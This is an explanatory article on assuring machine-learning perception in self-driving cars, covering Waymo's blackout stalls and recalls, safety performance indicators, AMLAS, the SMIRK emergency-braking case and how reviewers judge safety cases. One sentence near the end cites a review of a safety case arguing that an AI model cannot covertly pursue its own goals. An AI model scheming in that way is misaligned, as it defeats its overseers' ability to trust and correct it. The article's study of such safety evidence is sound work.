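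At a conference in January, the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, asked Waymo for figures on cars that stalled during the blackout. Waymo declined, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave the commission the figures in writing. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, totaling at least 53 hours. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the cars in the remaining cases. Waymo added that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops.

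According to Waymo, the cars had no notable trouble at dark signals for the first few hours. Requests began far exceeding the usual volume at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. It knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved a car.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed also on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments, describes a longer and more serious disruption. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a working fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. The city counted 42 incidents involving autonomous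 vehicles, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. In at least four incidents, emergency workers moved a car themselves.

The city cautions that it kept these records to run its services, not to evaluate robotaxis, and that it is difficult to separate the cars' effect from that of the power cut. But the accounts agree that waiting for an answer was a reasonable precaution for one car at one junction, and that hundreds of cars doing the same blocked streets that emergency vehicles needed. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) observed that some robotaxis were also blocking one another. Clearing them could mean moving particular cars first, which is hard for remote staff who deal with each car separately.

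CBS News reported that the cars lost contact with their base when the cellular network failed, whereas Waymo's filing attributes the long waits to the volume of requests. Adding staff might help with a high volume of requests, but not with a lost connection. Either way, the car needs something safe to do when no answer comes, such as leaving the junction and parking.

Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there take the outage into account and send fewer requests. This shortens the queue but relies more on the software's own decisions, which need separate evidence of safety. If all 7,000 crossings were safe, the rule of three puts the upper limit at about one dangerous crossing in 2,300. The limit for the software alone would be higher, because a person had confirmed some of the crossings.

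After the power cut, the DMV and the commission said they were looking into it. Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that operators can handle an earthquake, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, called for backup remote staff in a catastrophe. The state's new rules address part of the problem. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local officials can also declare an area off limits, which gives companies two minutes to direct their fleets out, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

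A fix for dark traffic lights does not cover every event that can stop many cars at once. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again during the city's Fourth of July celebrations, and that the mayor then asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies.

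## Watching for brittleness on the road and repairing it

The claims in a safety case can become false after launch even if nobody changes the car, for example when a road crew closes a lane in an unusual way. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) therefore treats a system's assurance as lasting only while the system operates within its scope, still works and still poses an acceptable risk. Developers have to monitor the algorithm's performance, its surroundings, data drift and any mishaps, and they may have to return to an earlier phase because of what they find.

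Pedestrians did not agree to share the road with experimental vehicles, so a developer should at least write down in advance what evidence would prove its safety case wrong and pay someone to look for it.

### Indicators with thresholds

UL 4600 calls such a measurement a safety performance indicator (SPI) and defines it loosely, as a performance metric related to safety. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) gives a stricter definition, in which an SPI is a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false. Smoothness in corners is worth measuring, but it normally supports no safety claim, so it is not an SPI. "Camera 1 misses 1% of objects" is not one either, because whether 1% is good enough depends on the other sensors and on where the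 car drives.

The safety case for a car with separate camera and lidar channels might claim that the camera channel dangerously misses the pedestrian in at most one encounter in 1,000. One indicator for this claim is the share of encounters in which the camera detector misses the pedestrian for more than five frames in a row, with a threshold of one in 1,000. The car cannot count a miss while it is happening, but software can count it afterwards by searching earlier frames for a pedestrian whom the lidar reported or the camera detector found late, for example at 12 m.

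If the developer pools all encounters, this indicator will not catch the detector's failure on reflective strips. Suppose that in a million encounters the camera detector dangerously misses 400 pedestrians for assorted reasons and all 500 who wear strips. The total of 900 is under the limit of 1,000. The developer therefore has to apply the threshold separately to each triggering condition in the fault model, where 500 misses in 500 encounters would cross it immediately.

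The other example tests an assumption about the street. The 1,500 clean staged trials with strips support the one-per-million target only if strips appear in no more than one encounter in 2,000. That share is the metric, and it is checked against the one-in-2,000 threshold in each district. Outside the rail depot, where one pedestrian in 20 might wear strips at the end of a shift, the assumption is false even though the detector has not changed and nobody has been hurt. Supporting the same target there would take 150,000 clean trials, so the developer would probably lower the car's speed on that street or avoid it at that hour. People or another sensor must count the strips, because a detector that misses them would record none.

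An SPI can cross its threshold without any car having to stop. Koopman and Kane separate SPIs from the monitors inside the vehicle because some violations are visible only in fleet-wide records. Their example is a budget of one incident of some type per 100 million km. A fleet that exactly meets this budget will still have two or more incidents in 26% of 100-million-km stretches but four or more in only 2%, so a fourth incident is good evidence that the fleet does not meet the budget. The developer must then find out what the safety case left out, decide whether the cars may keep driving in the meantime, and change the vehicle or the argument.

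### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the same work for the AI parts of a vehicle. It divides the work into field data collection, evaluation of the risk found in the field, countermeasures, and a last stage of retraining, revalidation, renewed approval and redeployment. Another subclause covers continual, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, so reviews are due even when nothing has gone wrong. According to Abbaspour and colleagues' summary, developers are required to have a response ready for unacceptable risk and to re-approve any modified AI system before it goes back into operation.

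In the jacket example, the field data would be the recorded runs of missed frames, and the risk evaluation would combine them with how often strips appear. A retrained detector would then need its own approval, however small the change. ISO explains in the introduction that AI uses vary too much and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements that would guarantee a low enough risk. Developers therefore still choose their own thresholds.

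The American federal government does not approve a repaired car before it returns to the road. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), NHTSA does not pre-approve vehicle technology, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

### Five Waymo recalls

Recalls are the best public evidence of how monitoring and repair work in practice. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update, and the company owns every affected car. NHTSA has published Waymo's filings for three recalls: *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) on school buses, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on floods and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) on freeway construction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE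 Robotaxi Fleet* describe two more that Waymo filed on 19 November 2026.

| Recall | Vehicles | Triggering condition | How the problem came to light | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped bus with red lights flashing or stop arm out | Waymo's field monitoring, from 22 September | Software update, 5 to 17 November |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Impassable water on a faster road | An empty car drove into a flooded lane on 20 April | Narrower ODD the same day, with a final remedy to follow |
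| Freeway construction, June 2026 | 3,871 | Ramp-closure signs, or cones marking a closed lane | 13 events in April and May | Limits on freeway driving, then a software update in June |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | "Unusual circumstances", not described further | 11 events between 1 October and 9 November | No freeway driving while Waymo develops a remedy |
| Officers directing traffic, November 2026 | 4,488 | Something blocks the car's view of the officer | A crash on 8 May | Software update, mid-September to 6 November |

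In none of the five does the public record establish brittle perception as the only cause.

Planning logic caused the school-bus failure Waymo reported. The software had long included features to keep the car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend. After that, a car yielding to a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the stop arm was still out. The software had detected the bus, since the car was already yielding to it.

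On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Waymo's field monitoring detected the event even though it led to no injury or citation. In October, engineers investigated a rising rate of such events and found the cause. The first cars received the fix on 5 November, 44 days after the first known event. By then, NHTSA had opened its own investigation in response to a media report.

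Waymo's cars were still illegally passing school buses after the software update. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin school district counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test, and the district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. According to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*, a bus camera recorded a violation on 19 December, a month after every car had the update. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether the remedy worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update.

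Some of the incidents probably had other causes. Atlanta's schools reported six cases since May 2025, and the August release cannot have caused any that happened before it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

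That question suggests that the software could not tell by itself whether the lights were flashing, which would be a perception weakness, but the immediate cause was a person's wrong answer. Waymo also told The Independent that it had collected data on bus light patterns with the district, which hints at a perception problem but doesn't prove one. NHTSA still lists the causes as open. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. But schools are closed for part of that period, and a violation that no camera or officer records produces no citation.

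In the flood, the car detected water it might not be able to cross on a road with a 40 mph limit, but it only slowed down. That is a failure of planning or of the requirements, not of perception. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. The flooding pause in Georgia and Texas followed in May, which suggests that these restrictions were not enough. NHTSA asked Waymo for an amended report because the original described no final remedy.

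The freeway construction recall is the most likely of the five recalls to involve brittle perception. Waymo said the cause was wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". In Phoenix, six cars drove past ramp-closure signs that Waymo said they "did not recognize". A detector may have missed the signs, or later software may have misinterpreted them. Waymo's remedy improved recognition, changed the priorities and made the car slow down when it may be in a construction zone. Because the remedy combined all three changes, outsiders cannot tell from it how much each cause contributed.

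Cars entered closed freeway lanes again after each repair. Waymo restricted freeway driving in April until it had improved how its cars respond to closures, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and resumed on 25 June. After the 11 events of October and November, California imposed its freeway ban. The April events involved signs at ramps, and those in May involved cones beside an open lane, so a repair for the signs may not have helped with the cones. The public accounts of the autumn events are not detailed enough to show whether the June software failed in a familiar scene or a new one.

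In the May crash that led to the recall over traffic officers, the car correctly stopped for an officer's signal. Cross-traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. As in the Uber crash in Tempe, the software had the right information and did not keep it. The record does not show which component dropped the officer's instruction, or whether it was a trained one. Waymo finished the update only on 6 November, so it is too early to judge whether the problem will return.

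### Why a repair can break something else

A programmer who patches one line of ordinary code can usually trace what else depends on it. Retraining changes weights that the network uses for every image, as a toy detector can demonstrate. Suppose it measures only how much reflective material an object has, *r*, and how closely its outline resembles a person, *h*. It reports a pedestrian when the score

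s = −r + 4h

is above zero. A person in an ordinary coat (*r* = 0, *h* = 1) scores 4. A person in strips at night, whose outline barely shows (*r* = 1, *h* = 0.2), scores −0.2, so the detector misses them. A reflective roadside post (*r* = 1, *h* = 0) scores −1, and the detector rightly ignores it.

Engineers now train on the missed person. Each step raises a weight in proportion to the matching feature in that image, and training continues until the person in strips scores 1. The rule is then approximately

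s = 0.15r + 4.23h

The detector finds the person, but the post scores 0.15, so the car brakes for roadside posts. If the engineers had included posts in the training images, the algorithm could have found weights that work for both the person and the post, such as −0.5 for *r* and 7.5 for *h*. Retraining is most likely to cause unnoticed errors on objects that appear in neither the training images nor the tests.

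Regression testing, which re-runs old tests on new software, has the same limit. A team adds a condition to the regression set because an earlier version failed on it or because someone expected it to cause trouble. If the old network always handled roadside posts well, the team had no reason to add them.

The team can reduce this gap by running the old and new versions on the same randomly chosen recordings and having people label only the encounters where the versions disagree. If 300,000 encounters contain no new dangerous misses, the rule of three puts the rate of such misses below one in 100,000. That bound is still ten times higher than a target of one per million, so there is good reason to release an update to a few cars first and compare their indicators with the rest of the fleet's.

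The school-bus recall shows that testing only the changed component is not enough. Waymo changed its prediction software, and the fault appeared in an existing planning feature. The recall report does not state whether the change involved retraining, but either way, only a test of the whole software chain with a stopped bus in the scene could have exposed the fault.

Engineers can also be wrong about what they have repaired. In a 2019 paper on safety arguments, Koopman, Kane and Black imagine a network that uses shirt colour to predict whether a person will step into the road, because the two happened to be correlated in its training data. Human testers vary age, size and weather but not shirt colour, because they don't expect it to matter. If the car fails a test and later passes it, the repair may have worked, or the actor may have worn a different shirt. They warn against treating a human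 explanation of a failure as proof that it is fixed. For the jacket, testers should repeat the trial with other strips, coats and walkers before they close the entry.

### Patch, retrain or restrict

The developer first has to work out how much harm the weakness could do while engineers work on it. A fleet like Waymo's, driving 50 million miles a quarter, would meet about 19 people in strips a week if someone stepped out every 100 miles and one in 2,000 of those people wore strips. Even a week's delay is too long if no other channel catches them, but the developer has time for a careful repair if the lidar reliably does.

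Restricting the ODD is the quickest response, as Waymo's same-day change after the flood shows. Maps don't show where people wearing strips will be, but the developer can route cars away from the depot at the end of a shift and cap their speed on dark streets, so that a car can miss many more frames and still stop in time. The developer then has to argue that slow cars do not create a new hazard for the traffic behind them.

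A patch suits a fault whose cause engineers can find in ordinary code. Waymo's school-bus fix stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the road over staying stopped, and a reviewer can read that rule. For the jacket, engineers could make the car brake for any upright, person-sized lidar object in its lane, whatever the camera detector reports. They could also leave the old network alone and add a small second detector trained only on strips. Together, the two would still find everyone the old network finds, but the second detector would add its own false detections of pedestrians.

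Retraining is the right repair when the weakness lies in the network, but it is usually the slowest because the team has to collect images of strips, train the model, repeat the tests for every listed condition and approve the new model. Developers will often need all three responses, restricting at once, patching within weeks and retraining when the data are ready.

Deciding when to lift the restriction is harder than deciding to impose it. Waymo resumed freeway driving nine days after it began the June update. The developer should require as much evidence to allow driving in the restricted condition again as it would to approve that condition for the first time. A few weeks without a failure are not enough if closures are rare.

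### Signs of poor monitoring

A developer that counts only crashes will miss most of these problems. Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus or closed-lane events. The useful signal was the rising rate of cars passing school buses, and each of those events was a near miss or a traffic violation.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the letter that began the agency's questioning of Waymo about school buses, is a good guide to the questions a monitoring programme should be able to answer. NHTSA asked for field reports and citations as well as crashes, for the metrics Waymo uses to assess safety, and for how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus. That last number is needed to calculate the rate of illegal passes per encounter. Austin's bus cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all vehicles, far more than Waymo's 24, but Waymo's rate per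 encounter could still be worse than that of human drivers.

The agency also asked how Waymo first learned of each incident, which is worth tracking as an indicator. If school cameras, passengers or journalists regularly find failures before the developer does, its monitoring has a gap, perhaps because it depends on the same perception software that failed. Outsiders may find such comparisons easier to make in California, where the April 2026 rules give the DMV a role in collecting data on autonomous vehicles' operations, according to a background paper by the California State Assembly (2026).

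A long record with no threshold crossings can look like success even when the monitoring isn't working. Suppose a developer has 50 indicators, and each has a 2% chance of crossing its threshold by bad luck in any quarter even though every claim is true. The chance of two years without a single crossing is 0.98⁴⁰⁰, or about one in 3,000. The cars may be much safer than the safety case claims, and if so, the developer can tighten the thresholds. Otherwise, the thresholds are too loose, or the data that would show a crossing aren't reaching anyone.

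## Arguing the case and judging it

A developer can learn something from a crossed threshold only because somebody wrote down the claim it contradicts. The safety case collects those claims and the reasons for believing them, and a reviewer must judge whether the reasons are good enough. A developer can present a complete case for a trained detector, backed by hundreds of thousands of test images, that does not reveal a group of pedestrians the car fails to detect reliably.

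### Claims, arguments and evidence

UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), the first edition of UL 4600, requires a claim-based safety case. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define the parts of a safety case in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a true-or-false statement about an object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test report, that establishes facts people can trust. The argument is the rule that explains why those facts support the claim.

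Suppose the developer of the car in the running example claims that its detector dangerously misses people in reflective strips in at most one encounter in 500. The evidence is a report of 1,500 staged crossings at night without a dangerous miss. The developer has to explain why results from hired walkers on a track apply to strangers on a street. The developer might point out that the team used many walkers, coats and strip patterns, and that nobody trained the network on those recordings. If every walker wore the same jacket, a reviewer could fully accept the test report and still reject the claim.

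Engineers often draw the safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols. The top claim is at the root, smaller claims branch from it, and evidence is at the ends of the branches. Assumptions have their own symbol and are a good place to start reading, because nothing in the tree supports them.

### AMLAS on a stop-sign detector

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the part of the safety case that covers a trained component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the stop-sign detector described earlier, whose requirements include placing each sign within 1.2 m of its true position. The detector is an illustrative example that nobody built. At the end of each of the six AMLAS stages, the developer completes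 a piece of the argument from a template.

**Scope.** The top claim is that the detector satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in a defined environment. The template attaches an assumption to this claim that the wider safety process identified the right requirements. AMLAS does not test that assumption. If the hazard analysis overlooked signs held by road workers, every later stage can succeed without anyone noticing the omission.

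The developer translates the vehicle's needs into requirements suited to a model. The example requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. The robustness claim is that this score holds as six features of the environment vary: rain, fog, glare angle, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage to the sign. Each feature has three or four levels, such as no, low, medium and high fog, which makes 1,728 combinations.

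The safety case can miss brittleness at this step. Experts choose the features from conditions that they know or expect to cause trouble, so the claim omits any trigger that nobody thought of, and no evidence gathered later will address it. Paterson and colleagues ask the developer to justify the choice of features but do not justify the choice in the example.

The score also has to stand in for the original requirements. Paterson and colleagues propose to show that a predicted box too inaccurate for the 0.90 threshold also breaks the 1.2 m limit. As worded, that would prove only that the threshold isn't needlessly strict. To support a safety claim, they would need to show the reverse, that any detector that breaks the 1.2 m limit also fails the threshold.

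The developer argues that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example, the images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that British roads do not use. A different camera took the images, and the team argues that it performs comparably. Few images show heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic rain. The argument therefore depends on how similar the two cameras are and how realistic the synthetic rain is. The team finds the shortage by checking how the features are distributed, but counts for single features can look adequate even when a combination, such as heavy rain on a half-hidden sign after dark, has no images.

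In the learning stage, the team logs each design decision, trains many candidate models and chooses the one with the best balance between missed and phantom signs. It starts from a network that someone else trained for a self-driving truck, assuming that the truck's roads look enough like the car's.

During verification, people independent of the developers test the chosen model on data not used in training. These data need not be balanced. Paterson and colleagues want them to over-represent difficult but realistic cases and to be collected "using an adversarial mindset".

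To check for fog, the team uses DeepCert, which can either test a network as simulated fog thickens or prove that its answer does not change. In the illustrative result, the detector's score falls below 0.90 once the fog level passes 0.5. The team may then argue that the detector is robust if fog in normal operation stays below that level. But 0.5 is a setting in a formula, and somebody has to show which real fog it matches. In the Passat study, three fog simulations each gave a different result on the same recording. Paterson and colleagues also accept that such proofs do not yet scale to many networks used in industry.

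At deployment, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the network's weights at lower precision, so the team repeats the verification tests on that hardware. It also logs its assumptions about the inputs the car will meet and arranges to monitor them. Paterson and colleagues report that when a team applied AMLAS to a decision aid for diagnosing prostate cancer, clinical use revealed hazards that nobody had identified during design, so the team had to re-evaluate its hazard analysis.

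They list as open questions how to define precise metrics for safety requirements, how to justify the data criteria on safety grounds, and how to keep the evidence valid through a system's life. The method covers only the component, so a developer has to combine it with a whole-vehicle standard such as ISO 21448.

### SMIRK, a case that anyone can check

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) present a full safety case with test results from a Swedish project. They applied AMLAS to an emergency braking system they built for a driving simulator, and published the code, the data and all 34 documents the method requires.

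SMIRK brakes for pedestrians on a country road. When its radar finds an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a YOLOv5 network uses the camera image to decide whether the object is a pedestrian. An anomaly detector then checks the image, and the car will not brake if the image does not resemble the training data. The team added this check to stop the car braking for objects such as traffic cones.

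The operational design domain is deliberately tiny, with at most one upright pedestrian walking straight, clear daylight, no other traffic and a top speed of 70 km/h. The simulated population consists of eight human figures. One company led the network's training, and engineers from another tested it on figures not used in training.

The table compares the requirements, as the specification words them, with the independent results.

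| Requirement | Detector alone | With anomaly check |
|---|---|---|
| Finds at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses at most 7% within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m | 0.21% (fails) | 0.015% |
| At most 1% of five-frame sequences contain two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% (fails) |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets every requirement, but only because the test report applies a limit of 3% to the bottom row. The specification allows only 1% of sequences to fail, and by that standard neither version of the system meets all four requirements. The detector alone fails partly because of how false positives were counted. About half of them were real children whose boxes overlapped too little with the correct ones, and braking for those children would have been right.

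The results by type of pedestrian show a bigger problem. The only adult man in the verification data was a construction worker. The detector alone missed him in 54 of roughly 69,000 images, but with the anomaly check the system missed him in 2,600. For a businesswoman, the misses rose only from 74 to 87. The developers had trained the check on a casually dressed man, a businessman and a woman in business-casual clothes, so it evidently rejected the construction worker as unfamiliar.

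All the additional misses happened within 50 m. If the construction worker appeared there as often as the other two figures, the system missed him in about 8% of those frames, which exceeds the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues examined children separately as "the most troublesome slice of data" and found a miss rate of 0.8% at that range. They did not do the same for the construction worker, although they require SMIRK to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance.

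The design makes such misses worse because once the anomaly detector rejects an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the encounter, whatever later frames contain. If the detector wrongly rejects a person even once, SMIRK will not brake for them.

Tests of the complete system did not expose this weakness. The team ran 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. SMIRK braked at the earliest possible moment in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 m or 20 m ahead, too close to avoid a collision. The construction worker appeared in four scenarios, too few to reveal a weakness of this size. SMIRK also ignored every cone, cube, pyramid and sphere placed in its path.

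Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real car. They found that the safety case grew large even for such a small domain. Because the case was open, their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, so the project largely removed the record of which company had contributed what.

### What the companies have published

Developers of real vehicles face far greater liability than SMIRK's partners and publish much less detail, though Waymo has described how it reasons about safety. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), the company divides its analysis into architecture, behaviour and operation, and supports its claim of no unreasonable risk with its mileage and accident record. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) adds that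 Waymo sets acceptance criteria for hazards in each of these layers. Waymo also runs a Case Credibility Assessment, which examines whether the structure of claims, arguments and evidence is reasonable and trustworthy.

Aurora, which operates self-driving trucks, published the framework of its safety case in 2021. The framework's top claim is that the company's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The claims beneath it are that the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy.

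Outsiders can criticise the reasoning in these publications and use Waymo's crash record to check the outcome. To find a problem like the one SMIRK had with the construction worker, a reviewer needs the miss counts for each group of pedestrians, from the exact version of the software that will drive the car. Neither a framework nor a crash record contains those counts.

### Who checks the case

Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes the standard's two kinds of assessment. In a self-assessment, experts from the development team examine the technical substance of the safety case. The independent assessor primarily audits whether the case is complete and traceable, with each claim linked to its evidence and each requirement to its test. The assessor reports how far the developer has conformed to the standard, but leaves out the contents of the case.

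In the SMIRK case, an audit for traceability should catch a limit of 1% in the specification that becomes 3% in the test report. It could easily miss the error with the construction worker, because every document is present and every link works. Finding that error takes someone who knows that anomaly detectors reject unfamiliar people and who asks for the results figure by figure. Under UL 4600, the people with that expertise are mainly on the team that built the system and wants to release it.

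A developer can reduce this weakness by hiring an independent assessor with technical knowledge and giving that person the raw results. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concerns the review of a case that an AI model could not covertly pursue its own goals, but its advice also applies to autonomous vehicles. It recommends that reviewers decide which parts of a case are weakest before they read the developer's opinion, so that the opinion does not bias them. Reviewers should also check that someone has assessed, communicated and accepted the risk behind each remaining doubt.

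### Questions for a brittleness claim

Conditions that a safety case excludes need especially close scrutiny. The example case in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) estimates how often a perception system will err dangerously. The estimate omits two of the ten sets of conditions because they are outside the operational design domain. The car must still be able to tell when it has entered them, as with any excluded condition.

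Guidance also differs on what independent testing requires. AMLAS requires that verification data never influence training. Guidance from the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, asks for verification independent of the development team but allows the verification data to overlap with the developers' own. A reviewer told only that testing was "independent" cannot tell which rule the developer followed.

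*Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) proposes a protocol for auditors with limited time. The auditors name the risky subsets in advance, such as distant or partly hidden pedestrians, spend most of their time checking those, and report the results without claiming more than a small sample can support.

| Question | Answer that satisfies | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Which conditions did you leave out? | A list, with evidence that the car recognises and avoids each one | The calculation drops them "because the ODD excludes them" |
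| Who chose the test data? | People outside the training team, who sought hard cases before seeing any results | The developers chose them, or frames from one video appear in both training and test sets |
| How does the result vary by clothing, age, distance and light? | Miss counts for each group, with the longest run of missed frames | One average, however good |
| Did you test the version that will drive? | The whole channel, with its monitors on, running on the car's computer | Results for the detector alone |
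| Does each pass mark match the requirement? | The same number in both documents, or a recorded reason for the change | A looser limit in the test report |
| How many independent encounters support the claim? | A count, with an upper limit on the failure rate | A count of images, most of them neighbouring frames |
| What would prove the claim false? | A threshold, a source of data that does not depend on the detector, and a named person who acts on it | "We monitor performance continuously" |
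| Which claim do you trust least? | A specific claim, with the remaining risk assessed and accepted | "None" |

The question about falsity is the quickest test of the eight, since a developer who cannot answer it hasn't made a definite claim. For example, no test could disprove the claim that "the detector is robust to clothing." The developer could instead claim that "the detector dangerously misses at most one person in 500 who wears strips at night," which a test could show to be false.

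Developers should expect reviewers to ask these questions about the monitors as well as the detector. In SMIRK, the monitor caused most of the additional misses, even though it was meant to make the system safer.

### Whether evidence about a component can carry weight

Some specialists doubt that even good answers to these questions can justify high confidence in a trained model. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes eight steps that engineers follow for critical systems such as aircraft flight control. They run from a description of the environment through hazard analysis and safety requirements to a specification, its verification and an assurance case. Trained models cause difficulty at the specification and verification steps because nobody has strong knowledge of how a particular model works.

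According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification. They attribute the accidents to mistakes in the requirements, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. A trained component loses the protection of verification, the step that has worked best in aviation, and is still exposed to mistakes in the requirements.

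Testing cannot make up the difference at very low failure rates, for the statistical reasons given earlier. In their longer report, Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend giving little credit to the trained part and guarding it while it runs with several layers of simpler systems, with conventionally engineered guards at the bottom. They compare this to the way engineers have long handled bought-in software of uncertain origin in critical systems. They criticise developers who instead seek assurance by carefully training and testing the model itself for often failing to assess potential harms realistically.

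Paterson and colleagues argue for evidence about the component. A developer who follows AMLAS has to trace each requirement on the model back to a hazard of the vehicle, which exposes gaps that a test score would not reveal. The developer also has to explain in writing why the data, the model and the tests are good enough, so that others can dispute the reasoning. Paterson and colleagues cite teams that have used the method for a wildfire alert system and for a program that recommends sepsis treatment, and they welcome independent trials such as SMIRK.

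The strongest point on their side, which Bloomfield and Rushby concede, is that a guard for a self-driving car has to know where other road users are, and it is hard to build one that can detect them without machine learning. The checkers described earlier avoid this dependence only by braking whenever they cannot prove that the road ahead is clear. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that both approaches are needed, and that engineers can choose how much credit to give the trained parts.

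So the dispute is mostly about quantity. By the rule of three, a developer can collect enough failure-free encounters to support a claim of one dangerous miss in 1,000 for a camera channel, but hardly enough for one in a million. Other channels and guards have to supply the rest of the risk reduction. The developer must then show that the channels and guards do not fail together, which the camera and lidar results described earlier make doubtful.

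SMIRK supports both sides. Its anomaly check, a guard built with machine learning, rejected a person whom the detector had recognised, so a system with such a guard still needs evidence about the guard itself. But ordinary component tests of the kind that AMLAS prescribes revealed the error, because the team reported the results for men, women and children separately and published the figures.

### Meeting the standard on paper

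UL 4600 sets no pass mark for performance, so one objection is that a developer could conform to it only on paper. The developer could write a plausible paragraph for every prompt element, choose an easy target and have an assessor from another department confirm that nothing is missing, and the public would learn only that the company conforms.

Koopman replies in the FAQ that the standard gives assessors a way to tell whether a safety case credibly explains why the vehicle is acceptably safe. Because the standard does not prescribe a technology or design, it doesn't lock developers into outdated ones, and each team can extend its case to cover its own concerns. His work with Kane on safety performance indicators adds a stronger answer. If each claim has a measured threshold, the developer's own records will show if a case that looks good on paper fails on the road.

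That answer depends on the developer choosing meaningful thresholds and collecting the data honestly. A company that writes a safety case with little substance can write meaningless indicators too, and both would pass an audit for completeness. Koopman's interest in a version that regulators could enforce suggests he sees a need for something stricter.

Pass marks alone would not solve the problem. SMIRK had them, and its average miss rate of 3.2% was well within the 7% limit, but its miss rate for one man in work clothes exceeded the limit. A regulator could also require the developer to meet the limit separately for every group and condition in its fault model, and to show the counts to a technical assessor not employed by the company.
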